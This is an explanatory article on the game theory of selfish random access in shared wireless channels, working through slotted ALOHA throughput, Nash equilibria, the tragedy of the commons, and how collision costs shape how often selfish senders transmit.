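# The tragedy of the commons in shared wireless channels: aggressive transmitters and the stability of networks of selfish agents

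## Shared channels, collisions and the terms of the problem

A shared wireless channel is a band of radio frequencies on which several devices send data within range of the same receiver. In some networks, a scheduler such as a mobile-phone base station assigns each device a time to send. In networks without a scheduler, each device chooses when to transmit, which engineers call random access. If two transmissions overlap, they collide and the receiver usually recovers neither. Random access works well as long as the devices limit how often they transmit. A device that transmits more often than its neighbours can gain a larger share of the channel, but its extra transmissions destroy some of theirs. If all the devices do the same, the channel fills with collisions and carries almost no data.

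Engineers studied overload in shared channels long before they studied selfish users. In the early networks, one institution owned the equipment and set every device to follow the same rule, so the open problem was how much traffic that rule could carry. According to *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture* (2010), MacKenzie and Wicker were the first to use game theory to analyse such a network from the individual user's point of view.

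### ALOHA and the collision channel

In 1968 the University of Hawaii began work on radio links between its central computer near Honolulu and terminals elsewhere in the islands. Abramson (1970), in *THE ALOHA SYSTEM*, explained that the terminals should share one channel because a person at a terminal sends a short burst and then nothing for a long while. A private telephone line can therefore stand idle more than 99% of the time, and a radio channel reserved for one terminal would be just as wasteful. In Abramson's design every terminal sent its packets (blocks of 704 bits, lasting 29 milliseconds) on the same channel as soon as they were ready. The central computer acknowledged each packet that arrived intact. A terminal that received no acknowledgement sent the packet again after a delay, and the delays had to differ between terminals, or the same two packets would collide again. The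 first terminal went on the air in June 1971, as Abramson reported two years later in *Packet switching with satellites*.

Abramson also calculated how much traffic such a channel can carry. A packet of duration T survives only if no other packet starts within time T before or after its own start. Let G be the load, the average number of transmissions per packet time, including those that fail. If transmissions start at random, a packet survives with probability e^(−2G), and the channel delivers Ge^(−2G) packets per packet time. This rate peaks at 1/(2e), about 0.184, when G is one half. For terminals that each produced a packet every 30 seconds, the limit came to 162 active users. Beyond that limit, collisions cause retransmissions, which cause more collisions, until the channel, in Abramson's words, "clogs up with repeated packets".

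Roberts (1972), in *ALOHA PACKET SYSTEM WITH AND WITHOUT SLOTS AND CAPTURE*, doubled the limit by using a clock to divide time into slots, each one packet long, and letting devices begin transmitting only at the start of a slot. Two packets then overlap completely or not at all, so the dangerous period shrinks from 2T to T. Much of the later theory starts from this version, called slotted ALOHA.

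The usual idealisation of a shared channel is the collision channel. In each slot a sender either transmits one packet or stays silent, and a packet gets through only if exactly one sender transmits. After the slot, every sender learns whether it was empty, successful or a collision. *Unsourced Random Access* (Andreev, Rybin and Frolov, 2025) sets out these assumptions and describes where real radios depart from them. A receiver can sometimes decode the strongest of several colliding packets, which is called power capture. Roberts had already calculated that, with terminals spread evenly around a good FM receiver and half of all transmissions succeeding, a slotted channel carries 0.60 packets per slot, against about 0.35 without capture. Newer receivers can also subtract a decoded packet from the recorded signal and so uncover another one beneath it. When devices send several copies of each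 packet to make this easier, throughput comes close to 0.8 in practice. However, sensors that all react to the same event transmit together, and they can do much worse than independent senders. The figures that follow hold for the plain collision channel with independent senders.

### What N equal senders can carry

Suppose that N senders always have a packet waiting, and that each transmits in any given slot with the same access probability p. One particular sender succeeds if it transmits, which has probability p, and the other N − 1 all stay silent, which has probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Two senders cannot both succeed in one slot, so the chances add up, and the total throughput in packets per slot is

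S(p) = Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

Abramson gave the general form in 1973 for senders with unequal access probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Sender i's throughput is qᵢ times the product of (1 − qⱼ) over every other sender j.

To find the best common value of p, differentiate:

S′(p) = N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np).

Total throughput rises with p below 1/N and falls above it, so it is highest at p = 1/N, where the senders together make one transmission per slot on average. The maximum is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is 0.5 for two senders, 0.387 for ten and 0.370 for a hundred. If N grows while the load G = Np stays fixed, the factor (1 − G/N)^(N−1) approaches e^(−G) and the throughput approaches Ge^(−G), which peaks at 1/e, about 0.368, when G = 1. Even at this peak, 37% of the slots are empty and 26% have collisions.

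Ten senders give the following picture.

| Access probability | Load | Empty slots | Successful slots | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% | 31.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 10.7% | 26.8% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

At p = 0.1 the channel carries 0.387 packets per slot. At p = 0.5 it carries 10/1024, or about 0.0098, so each sender transmits five times as often and delivers about a fortieth as much. Halving p from its best value of 0.1 reduces throughput by 19%, while doubling it reduces throughput by 31%.

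The value 1/N is the best setting only if all senders must use the same one. Abramson's formulas for two senders show that unequal settings can give a higher total throughput. Along the boundary of what the two can achieve, the first sender gets x² and the second gets (1 − x)², where x is the first sender's access probability. The total is 0.5 when they share equally, 0.82 when x is 0.9, and 1, the maximum, when the first sender transmits in every slot and the second never does. Total throughput is therefore a poor measure of how well a channel is shared.

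### Listening before sending

ALOHA terminals transmit without checking whether the channel is busy. Wi-Fi devices listen first, which engineers call carrier sensing. A Wi-Fi station that hears another transmission waits until the channel goes quiet, then waits a further random number of short intervals, and transmits if nobody else has started. The receiver acknowledges each intact packet. If no acknowledgement comes, the station treats the packet as lost in a collision and draws its next random wait from a longer range. Listening saves capacity because, as Andreev and colleagues explain, stations can recognise an idle slot in a small fraction of the time that a packet takes. Collisions still happen, because two stations may draw the same wait, and two stations on opposite sides of a receiver may be unable to hear each other. The random wait has the same role as the access probability, since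 a station that draws shorter waits gets to the channel more often and leaves less capacity for stations that follow the rule.

### Selfish senders and the commons

In this literature a "selfish" sender is one whose settings maximise its own payoff, for instance its own throughput minus the cost of the energy it spends. Each sender's choice is its access probability, and its payoff depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no sender gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, if uᵢ is the payoff of sender i, the choices q* form a Nash equilibrium when

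uᵢ(qᵢ*, q₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(qᵢ, q₋ᵢ*)

for every sender i and every alternative qᵢ, where q₋ᵢ* stands for the choices of all the others. The definition does not require a good outcome. All the senders may prefer some other set of choices that none of them can bring about alone.

The senders at an equilibrium also need not resemble the uniform population assumed by the formula Ge^(−G). In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Selfish Transmitters Sharing a Common Channel*, Inaltekin, Chiang, Poor and colleagues (2008) let the number of selfish senders on a collision channel grow very large and allowed them different payoffs. At Nash equilibrium, the number of transmissions per slot followed a Poisson distribution combined with finitely many Bernoulli distributions. The Poisson part comes from many senders who each transmit rarely, and each Bernoulli part corresponds to a single sender that still transmits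 with appreciable probability however many senders there are.

Selfish equilibria can be wasteful because of the congestion externality, the loss of throughput that a sender's transmissions impose on others but that the sender does not bear. On the collision channel, a transmission causes this loss only when exactly one other sender is transmitting, because that sender's packet would otherwise have succeeded. If no one else is transmitting, there is no packet to harm, and if two or more others are, their packets collide anyway.

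The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the same structure famous in 1968 with an argument about grazing. A herdsman who puts one more animal on common land keeps all the proceeds from it, while everyone who uses the land shares the damage to the grass. Each herdsman therefore gains by adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture. The reference article *Tragedy of the commons* traces the idea to an 1833 essay by the British economist William Forster Lloyd. It also records the main reply to Hardin, that many communities have long used a common resource without destroying it. Hardin's conclusion depends on the absence of rules and coordination, which fairly describes random access among strangers. *Dynamic Conjectures in Random Access Networks Using Bio-inspired Learning* (2009) gives a radio example in which nobody on a Wi-Fi network gets anything through if more than one selfish station cuts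 the range of its random waits to the minimum.

A channel, however, recovers faster than a pasture. Overgrazed land may take years to recover, but a collision ends with its slot and leaves the next slot undamaged. The ITU, the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio, describes the spectrum as a "non-depletable but limited natural resource". Lessig (2003), in *Wireless Spectrum*, went further and denied that anyone uses up spectrum as animals use up a pasture, or that radio waves literally collide. Lessig is right about the physics, as power capture illustrates, since a better receiver can rescue a packet that a worse one loses. But people whose receivers cannot separate the signals still lose the capacity of each slot in which a collision occurs, and some battery charge, even though no stock runs down.

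Recovery can therefore be immediate. If ten senders with an access probability of 0.5 all drop to 0.1, the expected throughput rises from 0.0098 to 0.387 in the next slot. However, the senders carry over failed packets from one slot to the next, and more packets may have arrived behind them.

### Three meanings of "stability"

Papers on selfish random access use the word "stability" for three properties that do not always occur together. For example, the bibliography of *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012) contains one title about the stability of slotted ALOHA with selfish users and another about stable Nash equilibria of medium access games, and the two may refer to different properties.

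The oldest meaning of stability concerns the backlog, the number of packets waiting to be sent or sent again. A system has backlog stability if the backlog keeps returning to low values. Andreev and colleagues test for this with the drift, the expected change in the backlog during one slot at a given backlog. If the drift stays positive as the backlog rises, the queue grows without limit and throughput falls towards zero. Abramson and Roberts both meant this kind of overload when they called a channel "unstable". Backlog stability makes sense only in models where packets arrive over time, so it doesn't apply to the table above, which assumes that N senders always have a packet to send.

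Game theorists have often asked instead whether a Nash equilibrium exists. *Dynamic Conjectures in Random Access Networks Using Bio-inspired Learning* lists this among the most investigated problems in game-theoretic work on the throughput and stability of random access. Existence means only that there is at least one set of choices in which no sender could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. It implies nothing about the length of the queues or whether the senders will ever arrive at those choices.

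In the third usage, an equilibrium is stable if the senders return to it after a small disturbance. A game in *Random Access Game in Fading Channels with Capture* helps show the difference. Each sender wants a fixed average throughput and transmits as rarely as it can while still getting it. The game has exactly two Nash equilibria whenever the demands are feasible. Senders in that game can also take account of the quality of their radio link, but a simpler version with ten identical senders behaves similarly. If each wants 0.03 packets per slot, all ten get exactly that when they transmit with probability 0.046, and also when they transmit with probability 0.181, which takes four times as many transmissions.

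Both are equilibria, but only the lower one is stable when the senders all keep resetting their access probabilities at the same time to meet their demand given the last round's collisions. If they start at 0.06, they move to 0.052, then 0.049, and settle at 0.046. If they start at 0.19, just above the higher equilibrium, they move to 0.20, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.67, after which no access probability is high enough to meet the demand. Even at the lower equilibrium, a sender's backlog is unstable if packets arrive faster than 0.03 per slot, because its queue keeps growing.

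## Why each sender gains by transmitting more and the others lose

The throughput formula for senders with unequal access probabilities shows how much a sender gains by transmitting more often, how much the others lose, and when total throughput rises or falls.

### What one extra transmission gains and destroys

Let A be the probability that every sender except sender i stays silent in a slot, which is the product of (1 − qⱼ) over all the others. Sender i's throughput is then

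Tᵢ = qᵢA.

A does not depend on qᵢ, so sender i's throughput is proportional to its own access probability, qᵢ. Any other sender succeeds only when sender i is silent, so its throughput contains the factor (1 − qᵢ). It therefore falls linearly as qᵢ rises and reaches zero when qᵢ = 1.

The total also depends on B, the probability that exactly one of the others transmits. If sender i transmits, the slot carries a packet with probability A. If sender i stays silent, the slot carries one with probability B. Total throughput is therefore

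S = qᵢA + (1 − qᵢ)B,

and raising qᵢ changes it at the rate A − B. To get from the probability that all the others are silent to the probability that only sender j transmits, replace the factor (1 − qⱼ) in A by qⱼ. Adding up over the others shows that B is A times the sum of qⱼ/(1 − qⱼ), so

dS/dqᵢ = A(1 − Σ qⱼ/(1 − qⱼ)),

where the sum runs over every sender except i.

An extra transmission by sender i delivers a packet with probability A and destroys another sender's packet with probability B, where B is the congestion externality. A sender that cares only about its own throughput ignores B, so it gains from transmitting more even when B is several times A. The channel as a whole gains only while A exceeds B.

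A sender that transmits in a slot with probability q has odds q/(1 − q) of transmitting. In 1973 Abramson wrote each sender's throughput as these odds multiplied by the probability of an empty slot, so senders on one channel share the successful slots in proportion to their odds. A sender with q = 0.5 has odds of 1 and a sender with q = 0.1 has odds of 1/9, so the first delivers nine times as much while transmitting only five times as often. The extra advantage arises because its transmissions interfere with the other sender's but not with its own.

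On a quiet channel, an aggressive sender can raise total throughput substantially. If ten senders each transmit with probability 0.02, together they carry 0.167 packets per slot. For any one of them, the others' odds of transmitting add up to only 0.18, well below 1, the point above which transmitting more would lower the total. If one sender raises its probability to 0.5, the total rises to 0.493, although each of the other nine loses about half of its throughput. Abramson had such cases in mind when he considered networks in which many people type at terminals and a few send large files, which can carry well over 37% of the channel's capacity. However, once one sender transmits in half of all slots, its odds alone equal 1, and any increase by another sender lowers the total if a third is also active.

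### Ten senders switch one at a time

When all N senders transmit with probability 1/N, each has odds of 1/(N − 1) of transmitting, and the odds of any N − 1 of them add up to 1. If one sender raises its probability while the others stay at 1/N, the total throughput therefore stays the same, however large the increase, and the sender's entire gain comes from the others' throughput.

The table starts with ten senders at 0.1 and moves them to 0.5 one at a time. The figures are packets per slot.

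| Senders at 0.5 | Each sender at 0.5 | Each sender at 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0387 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.1937 | 0.0215 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.1076 | 0.0120 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 0.0598 | 0.0066 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.0332 | 0.0037 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.0185 | 0.0021 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | – | 0.0098 |

The first sender to switch gains 0.155. Each of the other nine loses 0.0172, and nine such losses come to the same 0.155.

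The next sender to switch raises its throughput by 0.086, from 0.0215 to 0.1076. The sender that was already aggressive loses exactly that amount, and the eight still transmitting with probability 0.1 lose a combined 0.077, so total throughput falls by 0.077. Each extra transmission by the switching sender delivers a packet with probability 0.215 and destroys another sender's packet with probability 0.407. When one more sender switches, it gains 0.048, but the two aggressive senders lose 0.048 each and the remaining seven lose a combined 0.037.

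Each sender that switches from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies its own throughput by five and everyone else's by 5/9, whatever the others are doing. With three aggressive senders, each of the three still delivers more than it did at the start. With four, all ten senders, including the aggressive ones, deliver less than they did before anyone switched. Even then, a sender at 0.1 would still gain by switching, and a sender at 0.5 would lose four fifths of its throughput by going back. If all ten were aggressive and one returned to 0.1 alone, it would get 0.0002 packets per slot instead of 0.0010.

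When the first sender becomes aggressive, total throughput doesn't change, but measures of fairness do. Xie and Weber (2016), in *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff*, used Jain's index, which is the square of the total throughput divided by N times the sum of the squared individual throughputs. It equals 1 when all shares are equal and 1/N when one sender has everything. The first switch lowers it from 1 to 0.36. The index returns to 1 when all ten senders are aggressive, because their throughputs are equal even though they are almost zero, so it can't replace total throughput as a measure.

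The first switch also wastes capacity, even though total throughput stays the same. Xie and Weber explain that the senders cannot raise one throughput without lowering another if and only if their access probabilities add up to 1. After the first switch, they add up to 1.4. If the aggressive sender lowered its access probability to 0.4 and the other nine lowered theirs to 1/15, the aggressive sender would deliver 0.215 packets per slot instead of 0.194, and each of the others would deliver 0.0230 instead of 0.0215. But none of them will move first, because a sender that lowers its access probability alone delivers less.

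### When transmitting is free

A selfish sender has no reason to stop at 0.5. Its throughput is qᵢA, so whenever A is above zero, its best reply is to transmit in every slot. If one of the ten senders at 0.1 does this, the total throughput is still 0.387, but that sender gets all of it and the other nine get nothing. If a second sender does the same, every slot contains at least two transmissions and nobody delivers anything.

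*Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (Park and van der Schaar, 2008) derives all the Nash equilibria of this game. Each sender always has a packet, chooses one access probability q for the whole session and incurs no penalty for transmitting. Its payoff is its throughput multiplied by the value it places on a packet. A sender does best at q = 1 however low that value is.

Park and van der Schaar found that a set of choices is an equilibrium exactly when at least one sender has an access probability of 1. If every sender is below 1, each has some chance of finding the others silent and would gain by moving up to 1. If a sender is at 1, the others can't deliver anything whatever they do, so they can't gain by changing. The sender at 1 can't gain by changing either. The equilibrium is a monopoly if exactly one sender is at 1, and what Park and van der Schaar call a "network collapse"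 if two or more are.

The definition of equilibrium does not favour either kind, because a sender shut out by a monopolist gets zero whatever its access probability. Park and van der Schaar expect the collapse because q = 1 is weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than another choice and sometimes does better. If the monopolist paused in even one slot out of a thousand, a rival that always transmitted would gain that slot. A sender can follow this reasoning without knowing anything about the others. The argument is sound, but it only breaks a tie between equal payoffs. If transmitting reduced a sender's payoff even slightly, a sender that knew it was shut out would do better to stay silent.

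Why self-interest leads so far from the best total is easier to see from a single function that tracks every sender's incentive. In some games, known as potential games, one function changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player moves. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015), slotted ALOHA is one of these games, and with free transmission the function is

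−(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N),

which is minus the probability of an empty slot. A sender that improves its own throughput therefore reduces the number of empty slots by the same amount. In the ten-sender example, the first switch cuts the share of empty slots from 34.9% to 19.4%, and the difference is the 0.155 that the switcher gains. Selfish moves fill the channel with transmissions, and the function takes no account of whether those transmissions succeed.

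### Senders that react to their last attempt

Part of the waste comes from assuming that a sender uses the same access probability in every slot. Two senders that agreed to alternate would each deliver half a packet per slot. If they transmit independently with fixed probabilities and get equal shares, each can deliver at most a quarter of a packet per slot.

In *An Analysis of Generalized Slotted-Aloha Protocols*, Ma, Misra and Rubenstein (2009) let senders remember whether their last attempt succeeded. A sender transmits with probability p₁ if it did and p₂ if it failed. They describe ordinary slotted ALOHA as fixing p₁ at 1, which leaves only p₂ to choose.

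Senders can get a high total throughput and equal shares by always transmitting after a success (p₁ = 1) and retrying after a failure with only a tiny probability per slot (p₂ = ε). Whoever gets through then keeps the channel until another sender interrupts, which takes about 1/((N − 1)ε) slots with N − 1 senders waiting. The interruption causes a collision, which leaves all N senders waiting for about 1/(Nε) slots until one of them transmits again. The channel therefore delivers packets N/(2N − 1) of the time. This is 2/3 for two senders and 0.526 for ten, compared with 0.5 and 0.387 for senders without memory, and it stays above one half for any number of senders.

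But the others may wait a very long time for their turn, so Ma and colleagues also calculated what happens when the average run is limited. If each of ten senders holds the channel for about eight slots at a time, p₂ is 0.0147 and each delivers 0.051 packets per slot, so the total is still 0.508.

The same restraint makes the arrangement easy to exploit. A sender that sets p₂ = 1 transmits in every slot and succeeds whenever the nine others, whose last attempts have all failed, stay silent, which happens in 7/8 of the slots. Its throughput rises about seventeenfold, from 0.051 to 0.875, and the others get nothing. Ma and colleagues call such a sender "short-sighted" because it treats the others' settings as fixed. If all senders reason this way, they all transmit in every slot and throughput is zero. Memory lets cooperating senders achieve more, but without some limit on transmissions, selfish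 senders still reach the same equilibrium as before.

### How a transmission budget changes the outcome

Battery-powered devices cannot transmit all the time. Ma and colleagues represent this limit as a budget, the largest share of slots in which a sender may transmit. In *Modeling and Analysis of Generalized Slotted-Aloha MAC Protocols*, Ma, Misra and Rubenstein (2006) had already divided the slots in which a sender transmits into those in which it succeeds and those in which it collides. A sender's throughput, the share of slots in which it succeeds, can therefore never exceed its budget.

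A limit of this kind can make selfishness harmless. In the game without memory, every sender chooses the highest access probability its limit allows. If that limit is exactly 0.1 for each of ten senders, they end up at the best common value, but with a higher limit they overshoot it.

Ma and colleagues solved a game between two senders with memory and equal budgets. The leader fixes its p₁ and p₂, knowing that the follower will respond with whatever maximises its own throughput. The numerical solutions fall into three ranges.

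| Budget of each sender | What the two senders do | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Both spend the whole budget and deliver the same | Both deliver more |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Both spend the whole budget and deliver about the same | Both deliver less |
| Above 2/3 | The leader delivers more, and the follower leaves part of its budget unused | The gap widens |

The boundary at 1/3 is half of the 2/3 that two cooperating senders can carry together. Below 1/3, each sender can use its whole budget in long runs that rarely overlap, but above it, the extra transmissions mostly collide with the other sender's packets. Once budgets exceed 2/3, the leader can retransmit immediately after every collision. The follower then gets through only in slots where the leader's last attempt succeeded and the leader pauses, so it has to be careful not to cause collisions that trigger more retransmissions.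 When two senders have budgets this large and neither can move first, each does best to be mild if the other is aggressive and aggressive if the other is mild.

In the middle range, the two senders face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are selfish than when neither is. Ma and colleagues gave each sender a budget of 0.5 and a choice between a cooperative setting (p₁ = 0.98, p₂ = 0.02) and a greedy one (p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.28). Each cell of their payoff table lists the first sender's throughput first.

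| | Other sender cooperative | Other sender greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.3246, 0.3246 | 0.0034, 0.9288 |
| Greedy | 0.9288, 0.0034 | 0.2951, 0.2951 |

A sender delivers more with the greedy setting whichever setting the other uses, so both choose it, and each delivers 9% less than if both had cooperated. The loss comes from collisions. According to Ma and colleagues' formula for the share of slots in which a sender transmits, two cooperative senders each transmit in 34% of the slots and collide in about 1%, while two greedy senders each transmit in 49% and collide in nearly 20%.

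In the table's two unequal outcomes, however, the greedy sender exceeds the budget. According to the same formula, it transmits in about 95% of the slots, nearly twice what a budget of 0.5 allows, because it keeps sending after each success and the cooperative sender almost never interrupts. A sender with that budget could not deliver 0.9288 packets per slot.

The dilemma remains even if the greedy sender keeps to its budget by transmitting in half of the slots, chosen at random. Against a cooperative sender, it delivers 0.480 packets per slot and leaves the other 0.020. If both senders transmit this way, each delivers 0.25, compared with 0.325 when both cooperate. A sender still delivers more by being greedy, whatever the other does, but the gain is much smaller than in the original published table. Exploiting a cooperative sender raises throughput by about half, rather than nearly tripling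 it.

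## How the cost of a failed transmission sets the selfish equilibrium

Senders have no reason to hold back if collisions do them no harm, but a packet that collides uses as much battery charge as one that gets through. In *The Analysis of Nash Equilibria of the One-Shot Random-Access Game*, Inaltekin and Wicker (2008) assigned a cost to each failed transmission and worked out how often selfish senders would then transmit.

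### The break-even success probability

The game lasts one slot. Each of N senders has a packet and either transmits it or stays silent. A sender that transmits alone gains 1, a sender whose packet collides loses c, and a silent sender gets 0. The cost c is positive, and c = 0.5 means that a sender loses half as much from a collision as it gains from a delivered packet.

Let A again be the probability that all the other senders stay silent. Transmitting then has an expected payoff of

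A − c(1 − A) = (1 + c)A − c.

A sender expects to gain from transmitting when A, its probability of success, is greater than the break-even probability b = c/(1 + c), where c is the cost of a collision relative to the value of a success. So b is 0.5 when c is 1, 0.9 when c is 9, and 0.1 when c is 1/9. In *Selfish Random Access*, Inaltekin, Chiang and Poor (2012) reduce each sender's decision to comparing A with b. A sender transmits as often as it can when A is higher, stays silent when A is lower, and is indifferent when they are equal.

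Charging only for failures leads to the same decision as charging for every attempt, even though successful packets use energy too. If every attempt costs e and a delivered packet is worth v, transmitting is worthwhile when Av exceeds e, so the break-even probability is e/v. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective for Efficient Modern Random Access* (2024) describes this payoff as typical in both game theory and reinforcement learning.

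### Equal senders

Suppose all N senders have the same cost and use the same access probability p. At equilibrium p can't be 0, because any sender could then transmit alone and gain 1. It can't be 1 either, because every sender would lose c and do better by staying silent. A sender chooses a probability in between only if it is indifferent, which requires A = b:

(1 − p)^(N−1) = b, so p = 1 − b^(1/(N−1)).

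For two senders, the equilibrium transmission probability p is 1 − b, or 1/(1 + c). For ten senders with c = 1, it is 0.074, a little below the 0.1 that maximises total throughput. If c is only 1/511, ten senders transmit with probability 0.5, and the channel carries 0.0098 packets per slot. As c approaches zero, p approaches 1. *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks* (2010) gives p = 1 as the only symmetric equilibrium when c = 0.

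Each transmission succeeds with probability b, so total throughput is b times the load, Np. With c = 1, this gives 0.5 packets per slot for two senders, 0.371 for ten and 0.349 for a hundred.

To find the limit, write b^(1/(N−1)) as e^(ln b/(N−1)), which is close to 1 + ln b/(N − 1) when N is large. Each sender's access probability is then close to −ln b/(N − 1), and the load approaches −ln b. Because many independent senders each transmit rarely, the number of transmissions in a slot approaches a Poisson distribution with that mean. Total throughput approaches

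−b ln b.

Inaltekin and Wicker proved both limits. The probability of an empty slot also approaches b, so the break-even probability alone determines how a crowded channel divides its time.

| Break-even probability b | Cost c | Load | Empty slots | Throughput | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 1% | 0.046 | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.230 | 67.0% |
| 1/e | 0.582 | 1 | 36.8% | 0.368 | 26.4% |
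| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.357 | 70% | 0.250 | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.105 | 90% | 0.095 | 0.5% |

Selfish senders overload the channel when the cost of a failed transmission is low and leave it idle when the cost is high. At a cost of b = 0.01, they add transmissions until only one in a hundred gets through, because even that success rate is enough to offset the cost of the failures. But the load rises slowly as the cost falls. Halving a small cost adds only about 0.69 transmissions per slot.

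Throughput peaks at b = 1/e, where selfish senders produce the same load of 1 that a network designer would choose. Filio Rodriguez, Primak and colleagues (2013), in *A Game Theory Interpretation for Multiple Access in Cognitive Radio Networks*, calculated the corresponding cost for a finite number of senders by setting p to 1/N:

c = 1/((N/(N − 1))^(N−1) − 1).

This value is 1 for two senders and 0.632 for ten, and it approaches 1/(e − 1), about 0.582, as N grows. They also considered senders that know only the average number of competitors, which makes little difference when c = 1 and the number of senders follows a Poisson distribution with mean 15. Their equation then gives an access probability of 0.0496, compared with 0.0483 for exactly 15 senders.

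If the cost of failure is too low, a base station might raise the effective cost by exaggerating the noise on the channel. Inaltekin, Chiang and Poor tried this for five senders on a noise-free channel. With c = 0.1, the formula gives a total throughput of 0.205. If the base station announces that 80% of lone packets will be lost to noise, the senders transmit less and throughput rises to 0.407, almost the maximum. This works only if the senders believe the announcement, and a sender could discover that it is false by counting its own successes.

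### High throughput can still leave the senders with nothing

Inaltekin, Chiang and Poor conclude that selfishness causes no loss when the cost of a failed transmission has its best value, which is true of throughput but not of the senders' payoffs. At the mixed equilibrium, each sender expects the same payoff from transmitting as from staying silent, which is zero. With many senders and b = 1/e, the channel delivers an average of 0.368 packets per slot, while 0.632 transmissions per slot fail at a cost of 0.582 each. The total cost of these failures is 0.368 per slot, which cancels the benefit of the delivered packets.

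Cooperating senders would transmit less. With many senders and a load of G, their combined payoff per slot is

G((1 + c)e^(−G) − c),

which is highest when (1 − G)e^(−G) = b. At that point e^(−G) must be greater than b, so G is below −ln b whatever the cost. With c = 1, the best load is 0.315, while selfish senders produce 0.693. By cutting back, they would deliver 0.230 packets per slot instead of 0.347, but their combined payoff would rise from zero to 0.145.

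Selfish senders therefore overuse the channel even when half its slots are empty, provided c is a real loss such as battery charge. If c is a fee that someone else collects, the money isn't wasted, so throughput is a better measure of the total benefit.

### One sender transmits and the rest stay silent

The game also has N equilibria without randomness, in each of which one sender transmits and the others stay silent. The transmitting sender gains 1 and would get 0 by stopping, while any other sender would lose c by joining in. No such equilibrium has two or more transmitters, because each would lose c and prefer silence. Any positive cost c therefore rules out the certain collapse that is possible when c is 0, although the mixed equilibrium can still come close to it.

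A monopoly gives the highest possible total throughput and the highest combined payoff, both equal to 1. The difficulty is deciding which sender gets the monopoly. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* compares the two-sender game to chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does.

In *Coordination games over Collision Channels*, Altman, Jiménez and colleagues (2008) studied an easier version in which two senders choose between two channels. Every packet gets through if the senders reliably pick different channels, and half do if they choose at random. Both arrangements are equilibria, but the better one needs coordination, which Altman and colleagues consider often impossible. With only one channel, the senders also disagree about which equilibrium they want.

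If costs are equal, there are also intermediate equilibria, in which any group of two or more senders plays the mixed equilibrium among themselves while everyone else stays silent. Outsiders have no reason to transmit because they would succeed only in a slot that the whole group leaves empty, and the chance of this is below b. Together with the monopolies, these groups give 2^N − 1 equilibria, or 1,023 for ten senders. The theory gives no reason to expect the equilibrium in which all senders take part, although it is the fairest.

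### Why the sender with more to lose transmits more

Suppose now that sender i has its own cost cᵢ and break-even probability bᵢ, and that everyone knows everyone's costs. If all the senders take part with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, each must be indifferent. Let Z be the probability of an empty slot. The probability that everyone except sender i stays silent is Z/(1 − pᵢ), which must equal bᵢ. Therefore

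pᵢ = 1 − Z/bᵢ.

Multiplying the values of 1 − pᵢ together gives Z again, so Z = Z^N/(b₁b₂…b_N), and

Z = (b₁b₂…b_N)^(1/(N−1)).

All the probabilities are positive only if every bᵢ is greater than Z. This is the participation condition.

Surprisingly, the formula for pᵢ implies that senders with higher costs have a higher bᵢ and so transmit more often than senders with lower costs. With two senders, p₁ is 1/(1 + c₂) and p₂ is 1/(1 + c₁), so each sender's access probability depends only on the other's cost.

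Three senders with costs of 1, 1 and 2 have break-even probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3. Their product is 1/6, and Z is the square root of that, 0.408. All three probabilities are higher than Z, so the participation condition holds.

| Sender | Cost | Break-even probability | Access probability | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.184 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.184 | 0.092 |
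| 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.388 | 0.258 |

Sender 3 loses twice as much in a collision as each of the other two senders, yet it transmits about twice as often and delivers nearly three times as many packets. If its cost were also 1, each sender would transmit with probability 0.293 and deliver 0.146 packets per slot. Raising sender 3's cost from 1 to 2 therefore increases its throughput and reduces the others'.

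Sender 3 is indifferent only if senders 1 and 2 are both silent two thirds of the time, so they have to transmit rarely. Sender 1 is indifferent only if senders 2 and 3 are both silent half the time. Since sender 2 transmits rarely, sender 3 must transmit more often to meet this condition. Sender 3 doesn't gain from its larger share, because its extra successes only offset the higher cost of its failures, and its expected payoff is still zero.

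A sender whose failure cost is too low can't be part of this equilibrium. With three senders, the participation condition requires the lowest break-even probability to exceed the product of the other two. For senders 2 and 3, that product is 1/3. If sender 1's cost falls to 0.4, its break-even probability is 0.286 and the formula gives it an access probability of −0.08, so no equilibrium includes all three. Senders 2 and 3 can't share the channel without sender 1 either, because they would leave a third of the slots empty, enough for sender 1 to gain by transmitting. The remaining equilibria are the three monopolies and the pairings of sender 1 with either of the others. If sender 1 shares with sender 3, sender 1 transmits with probability 0.333 and sender 3 with probability 0.714, while sender 2 stays silent.

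The same reasoning explains why Inaltekin and Wicker found that suitable costs can turn almost any set of access probabilities into an equilibrium. The costs only have to make each sender's break-even probability equal to the chance that all the others are silent. For example, one sender at 0.5 and nine at 0.1 are in equilibrium if a collision costs the aggressive sender 0.632 and each of the others 0.274. An observer therefore can't tell from the access probabilities alone whether the senders are acting in their own interests.

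### Unequal costs in a large network

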